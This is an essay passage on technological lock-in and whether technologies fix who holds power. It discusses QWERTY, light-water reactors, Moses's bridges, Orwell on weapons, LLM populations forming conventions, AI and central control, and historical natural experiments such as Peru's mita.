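A newcomer can also overcome lock-in by making its technology at least partly compatible with the established one. Suppose A has 1,000 users in the example above. Its popularity is then worth 100 to the next adopter, so a new technology with no users must be better by more than 100 in other respects. If a converter gives the new technology's users 90 per cent of the benefit of A's network, the advantage needed falls to just over 10. A firm with a popular product may therefore have reason to make it incompatible with its rivals' products.

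### Technologies with and without owners

In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro examined the role of ownership. They called a technology sponsored if someone holds the rights to it and is therefore willing to invest in promoting it. In their model, some customers buy today and others tomorrow, and all gain from using the same technology. The owner of a sponsored technology can sell below cost today, build a large group of users and charge more tomorrow. Nobody has a reason to sell an unsponsored technology at a loss, because competitors can supply it too.

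Katz and Shapiro found that when neither technology has an owner, the one that is better today tends to win, even if the other will be better later. When only one has an owner, that one may win even if it is worse. When both have owners, the one that will be better later has the advantage, because its owner expects larger profits then and can afford to spend more now.

The contest between two home video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS, shows how the owners of competing technologies can influence which one wins. The history in Liebowitz and Margolis makes it hard to believe that the worse product won by chance, although writers on path dependence often cite the contest as such a case, as does the online appendix on Arthur's model. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, which in Arthur's model might have been enough for Betamax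 to win. But its first cassettes held only one hour of recording. The VHS format, from JVC and its parent company Matsushita, used a larger cassette, and by the time the American firm RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, they could record for four hours. Zenith, which sold Sony's machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, just below RCA's $1,000, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Both sides recruited other manufacturers, matched each other's prices and copied each other's improvements, so the main remaining difference was playing time.

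Owners can also learn from the theory. According to the Santa Fe Institute page, Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, said the company launched its Java programming language "based on Arthur's ideas". Once firms spend money to win an early lead, the lead is no longer a matter of chance, and the richest firm is more likely to get it.

An unsponsored technology has no owner to cut prices or sue competitors when a rival appears, but it also has nobody responsible for organising a switch. Whether it is easier or harder to leave than a sponsored one depends largely on whether people can switch one at a time. Anyone can change the keyboard layout on their phone without asking other users, but a driver can't sensibly move to the other side of the road alone. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, although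 a large majority had voted against the change in a referendum twelve years earlier. Parliament had the authority to set a date and the police to enforce it. No such authority exists for the internet's basic protocols, and operators have replaced them very slowly.

The owner of a technology can organise a switch when it wants one. Apple moved its Mac computers from Intel's processors to its own in about three years, and developers rewrote their software because they had little choice. But an owner can also make leaving expensive, as Nvidia does for AI developers whose code depends on its software. Ownership therefore often makes a technological path easier to change but a distribution of power harder to change, and AT&T is an older example of this.

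An open-weight model has some features of both sponsored and unsponsored technologies. Its developer can fund and promote the next version, as a sponsor would, but cannot take back the copies people already have or raise their price.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Most arguments about lock-in refer to the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, who designed it, found in the early 1870s that his machine's typing bars jammed when the letters were in alphabetical order. He rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. Later machines didn't have this problem, but by then typists had learned QWERTY and employers had bought QWERTY machines. Arthur thought that in most real cases of lock-in, people adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, their skills and equipment depend on it.

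The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of lock-in with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He attributed the layout's dominance to three conditions: the keyboard and the typist's training were useful only together, the cost of a typing system fell as more people used it, and retraining a typist on another layout was expensive. He also argued that this outcome was a mistake. August Dvorak had patented a different layout in the 1930s, and David repeated a claim that typists who retrained on it recovered the cost within ten days.

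Liebowitz and Margolis object that writers like David combine three different claims. First-degree path dependence means an early choice had lasting effects, though nothing better was available. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out to have been inferior, but nobody could have known it at the time. Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people knew, or could have found out, that another option was better and had a feasible way to get it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the weaker forms are everywhere, since every society inherits its buildings, laws and language. They doubt that the third-degree form is common and accuse its supporters of using evidence for the weaker forms to make it look plausible.

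*The Fable of the Keys* (1990) disputes the story that QWERTY survived even though Dvorak's keyboard layout was better. The best evidence for Dvorak's layout was a wartime study by the US Navy, but the paper points out that Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an expert on such studies and may well have been involved in it. Earle Strong's 1956 test for the US government gave a very different result. His typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they already had on QWERTY.

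This seriously weakens the claim that typists would gain by switching, but not the claim that history determined the layout. Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped the layout. His *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) found that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were efficient adaptations to their users' needs at the time. Galbraith and Kay's *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) traced the layout to deliberate design and a strategy to protect intellectual property. If that is right, QWERTY was less of an accident than David supposed, and Arthur's coin-tossing describes its origin poorly, though it could still explain why nobody dislodged it.

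In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David argued that critics had misunderstood what path dependence implies for policy. He suggested that economists who resisted the idea were themselves locked in to an old way of thinking.

A technology doesn't have to be inferior to lock in a distribution of power, so much of this dispute is irrelevant to questions about power. Liebowitz and Margolis want to know whether markets waste wealth, so they look for a feasible change that would leave people better off in total. A change that takes power from one firm and gives it to a thousand others might leave total wealth the same. By their standard there would be no error to correct, yet the distribution of power could be very different and last a long time.

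In a later survey, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, but added that less was known about other settings. Those include governments and armies, which played a large part in the next case.

### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, to cool the reactor and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

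The economist Robin Cowan explains the reversal in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). The US Navy chose light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When electricity companies began to order reactors, the makers of light-water designs already had years of experience. Light water was well established by the time other designs were ready, although Cowan reports that it was widely considered inferior to them. The Navy had acted like the buyer in Arthur's model who orders 21 units before anyone else arrives.

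The claim that light-water reactors are inferior is hard to check. Engineers have built far more of them than any other kind, so they know how light-water reactors perform after decades of improvement. They can only estimate how gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would have performed with the same investment. This problem affects nearly every historical claim that the wrong technology won.

The persistence of water-cooled designs is easier to establish, since they still dominate among new reactors. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the developers of Nuward, a small French light-water reactor, decided to redesign it around proven components after talking to customers. It also describes a start-up that gave up developing its own reactor and decided to offer fuel reprocessing to owners of light-water reactors.

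Westinghouse, which built the first large American light-water station, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and the Russian state company Rosatom has become the leading exporter of reactors, most of them light-water designs. So the American government's early choice of light-water reactors helped to fix the type most of the world builds, but not who builds them. Large states may have kept a different kind of power because they control much of the supply of enriched uranium that these reactors need, but they would have had some of that power under several other designs too.

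### Experiments on getting stuck

Each historical contest between technologies happened only once, but in a laboratory researchers can repeat a contest, decide which product is worse and control its head start. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). Their subjects chose repeatedly between two platforms, and the worse one sometimes had a substantial head start. In sixty runs the subjects never got stuck on the worse platform, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST (2010), Hossain's university at the time, summarised the result as the market always going to the superior platform.

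Groups do not always escape a worse outcome, even when they know a better one exists. In an experiment by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990), each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned more when the lowest number in the group was high, but lost money by choosing above it. If everyone chose 7, each player would earn $1.30 a round, against $0.70 if everyone chose 1. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice fell to 1 within ten rounds and stayed there. Pairs who played together repeatedly usually reached 7. One cautious player is enough to hold down everyone's earnings in this game, whereas a new platform can succeed without attracting everyone at once, so Hossain and Morgan's result may be the better guide to markets. But a subject who tries a new platform in the laboratory risks only a few pence and can go back in the next round, which a firm that rebuilds its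 factory cannot do.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested a different part of Arthur's theory, the claim that chance decides which product wins. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 website visitors. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so the researchers could compare eight outcomes from the same starting point.

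Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when people could see the download counts. Which songs succeeded also varied from one world to another. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th of the 48 among people who chose without seeing the counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second round, in which the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Still, the best songs rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

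Salganik and Watts then created a false lead in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) by showing a new group of visitors the download counts in reverse, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. This is weak evidence against the strongest form of Arthur's result, in which the early lead is final. It is weak because Arthur's adopters lose a real benefit by choosing the technology that others have rejected, while visitors to the music market could enjoy an unpopular song just as much and mostly used the counts as a hint about what was good.

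### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

In Arthur's model, no individual can reverse the outcome once everyone prefers the leader, but a minority that refuses to follow the majority might. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli measured how large such a minority must be. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in pairs, and each proposed a name for a face in a picture. Both earned money if their names matched. Nobody could see the whole group, but each group soon settled on a single name.

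The researchers then added people who always proposed the same new name. These people had little effect when they made up less than about a quarter of the group. At about a quarter, most of the others switched to the new name. The change was so abrupt that one or two extra people could make the difference between failure and success.

The threshold of a quarter in Centola and colleagues' model rises when people remember more of their past encounters, because each new experience then counts for less. The old name also had no advantage except that others used it. Nobody had spent years learning it or earned a fee each time someone said it. A company that earned such a fee would have a reason to find the dissenters and pay them to stop.

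Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Baronchelli repeated the naming game with AI language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Each group had 24 to 200 copies of a model. Each copy remembered only its own recent encounters and earned points for choosing the same name as its partner. The groups settled on a shared name without central direction, as the human groups had. Some names won much more often than others, even when a single copy with no past encounters showed no preference between them. The bias came from the encounters, so testing one model alone would not have revealed it.

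Committed minorities could overturn these conventions too, but the number they needed varied widely with the model and with the name the group had already adopted. Ashery and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Even so, a society of AI agents could form a convention that nobody designed, and reversing it might be easy or very hard depending on details that the agents' users cannot see. A shared habit of buying from one supplier would give that supplier power, unlike a shared name for a letter or a face.

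### Dividing money when the last division stands

In all of these experiments people choose a product or a name, and nobody gains power over anyone else. Marco Battaglini and Thomas Palfrey came closer to studying a lasting distribution of power in *The Dynamics of Distributive Politics* (2012). They asked committees of three to divide a sum of money, round after round. In each round the computer picked one of the members' proposals at random, and the committee chose by simple majority between it and the previous round's division. The winning division set what everyone earned in that round and became the default for the next. The game ended at random, so the members never knew which round would be the last.

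Any two members could outvote the third, so a new majority could overturn any division. Theory predicts that if members care only about how much money they can expect in total, whoever gets to propose will eventually take the whole sum, with the support of a member who was already getting nothing. The money would then pass from one proposer to another indefinitely, which locks in a distribution where one member has everything but not which member that is.

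Battaglini and Palfrey found that existing divisions tended to persist. Members mostly voted for whichever option gave them more in the current round, with little thought for later rounds. The results also suggested that members preferred a steady income to an equal chance of everything or nothing, which gives them a reason to keep a moderate division once they have one. So a distribution can last for some time even without a veto, a supermajority rule or a threat of force, because it stays in place until members agree on another.

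This experiment bears on power more directly than the music market does, but its committees differ greatly from an industry or a state. Each consisted of three students dividing a small sum for an hour, who had no heirs and could not leave to form another committee. More importantly, the experimenters protected the rules, so a member who had done well in ten rounds could not spend the winnings on a better chance of making the next proposal, bribe another member or abolish the vote. The elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model spend their wealth in this way. The committees also had no technology to control. A closer test would let the members who earned most in one round buy the machine that counted the votes in the next.

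## Arguments about whether a technology settles who holds power

The committees in Battaglini and Palfrey's experiment divided money, and technology played no part. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that in real communities the choice of a technology can itself decide who has power over whom. He claimed that people can settle a dispute through the design of a particular device, when a different design would have settled it differently. He separately claimed that some technologies require certain political relations, or strongly favour them, however engineers design them.

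### Designs that settle a dispute

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. According to Winner, who relies on the historian Robert Ozanne, the machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run. But unskilled men could operate them, so McCormick could replace the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, and by then the union was gone. The change in power outlasted the machines, so a technology can shift power without itself becoming locked in.

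Winner's example of the tomato harvester involves no such plan. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton. The machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. We can't know from these figures how many small growers would have given up anyway. Still, an expensive machine could favour large farms even if its inventors didn't intend it to.

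Winner thought that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. Their equipment, investments and habits then make the choice hard to reverse, so he likened innovations to "legislative acts" that last for generations. But one of his own examples suggests that legislation can sometimes undo what builders have done. The design of buildings, buses and pavements had long shut disabled Americans out of public life, mostly through neglect. That design began to change after disabled people campaigned in the 1970s.

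### The dispute over Moses's bridges

Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built. Some cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for twelve-foot buses. Winner, following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, wrote that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from places such as the public park at Jones Beach.

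In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found the evidence for this weak. Caro's account rested on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. American parkways almost always barred buses and lorries anyway, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. Visitors could also reach Long Island's beaches by rail or by many ordinary roads. In 1951 Moses blamed an 80-cent fare for keeping low-income families away.

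Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella later compared the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those on other parkways of the period and found them "substantially lower". NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, and treats this as support for Caro. The Manhattan Institute objects that a low bridge doesn't prove a racist motive, and cites a 1937 timetable with several daily bus routes from Queens to Jones Beach. History News Network quotes an email saying that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost.

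Moses may well have wanted the bridges to keep people out, but they probably made little difference to who reached the beach. Joerges concluded that power does not lie in the shape of an object. It lies in authorisation, meaning the rules and rights that determine who may use the object and how. (In a reply to critics, Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, denied that he had set out to disprove Winner's account.)

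Much of Winner's argument survives Joerges's objection. The cases of McCormick's machines and the tomato harvester do not depend on the bridges, and a physical structure can make a rule harder to reverse even if it did not create the rule. New York could lift a ban on buses quickly, but buses still could not pass until it rebuilt the bridges. The objection does show that anyone making a claim like Winner's has to establish that different hardware, under the same rules, would have changed who could do what.

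### Software as a kind of law

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig repeated the story of the bridges in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), but his main subject was software. He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, prices and "architecture", meaning how the physical or digital world is built. Online, the architecture is code, so the people who write the code regulate everyone who uses it. One of his examples was America Online, an early internet company whose chat rooms held at most 23 people. Customers could not hold a mass meeting there about the company's policies, even though no rule forbade it.

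A rule in code is often harder to see than a law. Legislatures normally publish their laws, whereas a reader who can't copy a page from an e-book may not know whether the publisher forbade it or the device lacks the function. People also have less say over code. They can vote for legislators, but they can usually only accept a program's terms or stop using it, and stopping gets harder once everyone they know uses it.

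Someone who breaks a law can argue in court that it is invalid or doesn't apply, and the police can ignore a trivial breach. Code usually prevents the forbidden act, so there is no breach to argue about. Companies sometimes let users appeal against their decisions, and European Union law now obliges most online platforms to do so, but in that case the right of appeal comes from a law.

Code differs from a constitution most in how its rules can be repealed. The owner of a program can change a rule for millions of people overnight, without a vote, while the users can't change it. Code therefore gives power to whoever is entitled to alter it, and that entitlement usually comes from copyright and contracts, much as Joerges would expect. If users have the source code and permission to modify it, they can remove a rule they dislike. Lessig argued that open code therefore limits the power of governments,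 because they gain little by ordering programmers to build in a control that any user can remove.

### Technologies said to require a political order

In 1872 Friedrich Engels told anarchists that a revolution could not abolish authority, because cotton mills, railways and ships would need it whoever owned them. Winner separates two versions of this kind of argument. A technology *requires* a political arrangement if it cannot work in practice without it. It is *strongly compatible* with an arrangement if it fits that arrangement best but could work under others. One clear counterexample can refute the claim that a technology requires an arrangement, but testing whether the two are strongly compatible means comparing many cases. Winner also asks whether the arrangement concerns only the people who operate the technology or the whole society around them.

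Nuclear power was the main example in the 1970s. The environmentalist Denis Hayes, whom Winner quotes, thought that perhaps only a totalitarian state could rely on it safely. France is a counterexample. It has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power since the 1980s and recycles plutonium from its reactors, yet its voters have repeatedly voted governments out. Democracies can also give up nuclear power, as Germany did when it shut its last reactors in 2023.

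The claim that nuclear power requires a strict hierarchy on site and some policing outside it is much easier to defend than the claim that it requires a totalitarian state. Nuclear plants need trained operators, guards and background checks. Plutonium can be used in bombs, and the legal scholar Russell Ayres warned in 1975 that a theft would create overwhelming pressure to suspend civil liberties until the police recovered it. Winner worried about the long-term harm to freedom, and French citizens may have lost some liberties in smaller ways even though elections have survived.

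Supporters of solar power made only the weaker claim. They said that it made more sense to build solar equipment in many small installations than in a few large plants, and that local communities could understand and control it. Winner rightly doubted that local control would come about by itself. The same panel works on a family's roof or in a large company's desert plant, and factories in China make most of the world's panels. Unlike nuclear power, solar power allows households to own their supply, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

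Even if a technology does require a certain form of authority, that may do little to determine who holds power. If Engels was right that a ship at sea needs a captain, the ship still doesn't determine who the captain is, whether the crew elects him or how long he serves. Winner adds that a ship in dock needs only a caretaker. The atomic bomb is his clearest case of a technology that requires a rigid chain of command, yet both elected presidents and dictators have headed one.

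### Costly weapons and cheap ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He wrote that muskets had helped the American and French revolutions succeed, and that smuggled rifles had let Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans fight for their independence.

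Orwell expected the atomic bomb to concentrate power further, because only three or four countries could afford to make it. He predicted that two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world, tacitly agree not to use the bomb on each other, and dominate everyone else. He thought this arrangement might be as stable as the slave empires of antiquity. He based this prediction of power lock-in almost entirely on the cost of the bomb.

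Orwell allowed that there would be exceptions, so a fair test would need many cases. A researcher would have to decide which weapon was dominant in each period and how much it cost relative to what ordinary people could afford, without first looking at how the governments of the period turned out. Power should then become more concentrated after a costly weapon takes over and less so after a cheap one does. (Scholars have run statistical tests of related claims about farming and military technologies.)

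The decades since 1945 fit Orwell's forecast only in part. Few countries have the bomb, and the two superpowers never fought each other directly. But most colonies became independent within thirty years, though he had expected their prospects to get worse. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 despite having thousands of warheads, and the Taliban outlasted the United States in Afghanistan with rifles and home-made bombs. The most destructive weapon may not be the dominant one if nobody dares to use it.

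Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". This condition is sensible, but it makes his rule harder to refute, because whenever a cheap weapon fails to protect people, a defender of the rule can say that their rulers had found an answer. Cheap weapons may also help aggressors as much as the weak, which is one reason some people propose favouring defensive technologies instead.

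### Selection by competition

States often adopt costly weapons that they would rather nobody had. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a mechanism that could explain this. Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society in the process. Many scholars reject it because close studies of particular inventions usually find that people made choices. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. A single factory may have had several workable designs, even though societies had far less choice about the broad course of technology over centuries.

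He calls his mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete for wealth and security, and some ways of combining technology and social organisation make them richer or stronger. Societies that adopt these combinations can conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into imitation. Eventually most surviving societies are organised in the more effective way, even if nobody wanted that outcome.

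How fast a more effective arrangement spreads depends on how fierce the competition between states is. Suppose one state in ten uses it. If conquest and imitation raise the ratio of users to non-users by half every decade, nine states in ten will use it after about 110 years. If the ratio rises by only 5 per cent a decade, this takes about 900 years, and by then a better arrangement will probably have appeared.

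If Dafoe is right, rival societies should grow more alike in whatever affects their wealth and military strength, but can still differ in other ways. Resistance to a technology should last longest where competitors can't reach. A state that refuses an effective technology on principle should eventually have to adopt it or lose its independence.

Competitive pressure doesn't always produce adaptation. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state while Qing China failed. A defender of Dafoe could cite the fall of the Qing dynasty in 1912 as evidence of selection, but it came seventy years after the dynasty's defeat in the First Opium War. Unless the theory specifies how long selection takes, almost any delay is consistent with it. The theory also needs to define "effective" without reference to what survives, or its claim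 that the effective survive is true by definition.

Selection can't favor one arrangement over others that work equally well, and there may be many of these. *No True Scotland*, a post on the blog criticalmaas, collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths are viable than people tend to assume. One popular counterexample to determinism, that Japan deliberately gave up guns for swords under the Tokugawa shoguns, is weaker than it looks. Joerges cites a review by the historian Conrad Totman, who says the Japanese neither intended this nor did it. Competitors can also agree not to pursue a technology, as most states have with biological weapons, though each then has to trust the others or be able to check on them.

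Where competition does select among organisations, it tends to lock in the kind that survives while threatening the people who run it. In the 1870s Japan's new government, led largely by former samurai, took away the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. The reforms strengthened the state and ended the privileges of the class that had governed it. Competition could keep power with large industrial states for centuries while particular rulers, classes and even countries gain and lose it.

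### Local knowledge and central control

Competition might favour decentralised organisations if the people on the spot know things that headquarters can't. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this argument against central planning in 1945. A shopkeeper knows what customers want this week, but much of that knowledge is hard to write down or arrives too late to be useful elsewhere. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how powerful AI could weaken this argument.

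In a hypothetical example, two café managers and a headquarters first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts effort into the business, for example by learning local tastes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Finally, they divide the proceeds according to what each would add if the three joined the business in a random order. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can still use it if she falls out with headquarters.

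Let *v* be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and her own café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this value by *λ*. If she works alone in a café that she owns, she gets only a fraction *α* of it. In a third of the possible orders she joins last, and her reward for effort is the same whoever owns the cafés. In a sixth of them she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining half she joins before headquarters and can use only what she owns. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, her reward for extra effort is:

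- *λv* / 6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- *v* / 6 + *αv* / 2 if each manager owns her own

Central ownership gives a manager the stronger incentive when *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. Headquarters always has more reason to invest if it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. For example, if a manager can achieve 20 per cent as much alone, coordination must raise the value of effort by more than 60 per cent for this condition to hold.

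In Hayek's case, only the manager can hold the local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café is worthless to anyone without that knowledge. Ownership by headquarters then gives the managers less reason to invest without giving headquarters any more, so local ownership is better. AI changes this if it can turn the knowledge into data that headquarters can use, because the condition *λ* > 1 + 3*α* then applies again.

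Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. With *N* cafés, of which it can coordinate only *K*, central ownership is sure to be better if:

*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

To guarantee that central ownership is better with 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 cafés, but by only 1.2 if it can handle all of them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle. Central ownership may be better even when these conditions aren't met.

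Decentralisation can still prevail for several reasons. Some knowledge may remain hard to record, such as a doctor's experience of rare cases or a salesperson's sense of a customer's mood. A local decision-maker can react faster when milliseconds matter or, on Mars, when a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Even a contract between machines cannot cover every contingency, so local AI systems may need authority of their own. Laws on competition, privacy or professional licensing can prevent centralisation, and people may want a human judge or doctor to decide. If AI lets café managers use what only headquarters used to know, they may also be able to run their cafés without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nevertheless think central control will keep its advantage where coordination matters a great deal.

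Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. In American retailing, the four largest firms' share of the market rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Computers probably contributed to this, but so did mergers and cheap imports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of stronger AI.

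The model compares how much different ownership arrangements produce, assuming that the parties agree on the best one. It does not show that the arrangement would last, or which firm would be the headquarters. Separately, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that large firms could turn economic power into political power by lobbying and controlling the information people see. They also expect people with less authority to invest less in their skills. That could make centralisation hard to reverse, because if café managers follow instructions from headquarters for twenty years, there may be none left who know how to run a café.

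### When a locked-in path would also fix who has power

A technological path that is hard to leave would also keep power concentrated in the same hands under four conditions.

1. The technology itself makes a difference to who can do what. If another design would have left everyone with the same options under the same rules, as Moses's bridges may have done, the power comes from the rules.

2. The path depends on something that a few people control and others can't easily copy or do without. This could be enriched uranium, a factory or the right to change a program. Everyone who types depends on QWERTY, but nobody can withhold it.

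3. Newcomers can't take over that control while staying on the same path. Light-water reactors failed this condition, since Rosatom could overtake Westinghouse without inventing a new kind of reactor.

4. The people in control can use their advantage to defend it against courts, governments and foreign competitors. McCormick needed his machines for only three years because they had broken the organisation that could have resisted him.

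A path that spreads power out would need different conditions to last, because it gives nobody in particular the means or the motive to defend it. The technology would have to stay cheap enough for many people to own, nobody could gain control of something else that all of them need, such as ammunition or spare parts, and no stronger, more expensive technology could overtake it. Rifles were cheap enough for many people to own for more than a century and are still cheap almost everywhere, but in Orwell's account they stopped protecting small nations once large ones had tanks and bombers.

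## Historical evidence on institutions, technologies and power

Countries that once depended on irrigated farming are less democratic today than countries where farmers relied on rain. Irrigation may have helped rulers dominate their subjects. But perhaps only strong rulers could build large canals, or a dry climate affected politics in some other way. Comparing the two groups is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

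### How a natural experiment isolates a cause

In a medical trial, researchers assign patients at random to get the drug or not, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. Researchers cannot assign canals or forced labour to countries this way, so they look for natural experiments, cases in which something unrelated to the outcome determined the assignment.

Old borders can help researchers isolate the effect of an institution. If a law applied on only one side of a border, and the villages on both sides were otherwise alike, a sudden difference in living standards at the border is probably due to the law. Reforms imposed by a foreign army can provide similar evidence, because the places that received them did not choose them. For a technology such as irrigation, researchers often use the land's suitability for it in place of its actual use, because rulers can influence where canals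 are built but not how much rain falls.

All these designs assume that the places compared did not differ in some other important way. Researchers can test this assumption but never prove it. Even convincing evidence of an effect does not show how the effect persisted for centuries. Many of the best studies measure income or the growth of towns, so they provide only indirect evidence about power.

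### Institutions that left a mark after their abolition

From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government in Peru and Bolivia made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) compares places just inside the *mita*'s boundary with places just outside.

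Spanish officials chose the communities by their distance from the mines and their altitude, because they believed that only highlanders could survive the work. Much of the boundary therefore follows the steep edge of the Andes, where the climate and population also change. Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where neither changes at the boundary. Within 50 kilometres of the line, the land on both sides averages about 4,100 metres above sea level. Just before the mita began, Spanish inspectors judged that communities on the two sides could afford similar taxes.

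In 2001, households in the former mita districts consumed about 25 per cent less than households outside them, and children there were about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Dell estimated the effect on consumption in three ways, each allowing for gradual changes across the landscape, and found an effect of similar size each time. But with the most flexible method, which used latitude and longitude, the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect. The consumption survey also covered at most 71 districts. The evidence on children's height, which came from more than 100,000 schoolchildren, was somewhat firmer.

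Dell traces the difference to land and roads. The colonial government discouraged large estates (haciendas) inside the mita area to protect its supply of miners. Mita districts had about one hacienda each in 1689, and Dell estimates that the mita had reduced the number by about eleven per district. Hacienda owners elsewhere had secure land titles and enough influence to get roads built. In the old mita area, Peru abolished communal landholding without giving peasants titles they could enforce, and aspiring landowners took much of the peasants' land by fraud or violence. Paved roads now reach 18 per cent of mita districts and 40 per cent of the others.

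Other channels are possible. Olken notes in his lecture slides, *Deep Determinants*, that local indigenous leaders had to find the conscripts, which may have reduced trust and encouraged people to leave. Seventeenth-century records from 29 districts suggest that people moved out of the mita area. Migration could explain part of the gap if healthier or more skilled people were more likely to go.

The districts with fewer powerful landowners ended up poorer, so having no landlord did not make small farmers without enforceable rights better off. Dell argues that the landowners, although they had no wish to enrich the masses, protected people from a state that exploited them even more.

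The mita's effect on income outlasted every distribution of power involved. Spain lost Peru in the 1820s, and in 1969 Peru's government ordered the complete dissolution of the haciendas. By 1994, land was somewhat more equally distributed outside the old mita area than inside it, because the area outside had more estates to divide. The roads remained, and small farmers still use them to reach markets. An institution can therefore harm people two centuries after its abolition without keeping anyone in power.

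The French invasion of Germany after 1792 provides evidence about what happens when outsiders remove an old elite. The French abolished guilds, which controlled entry to most urban occupations. They also ended many of the nobility's privileges and introduced equality before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011) compared 19 German territories by how many years they spent under French rule. They argue that France chose where to expand for defensive and ideological reasons, and could not have known which places would later industrialise.

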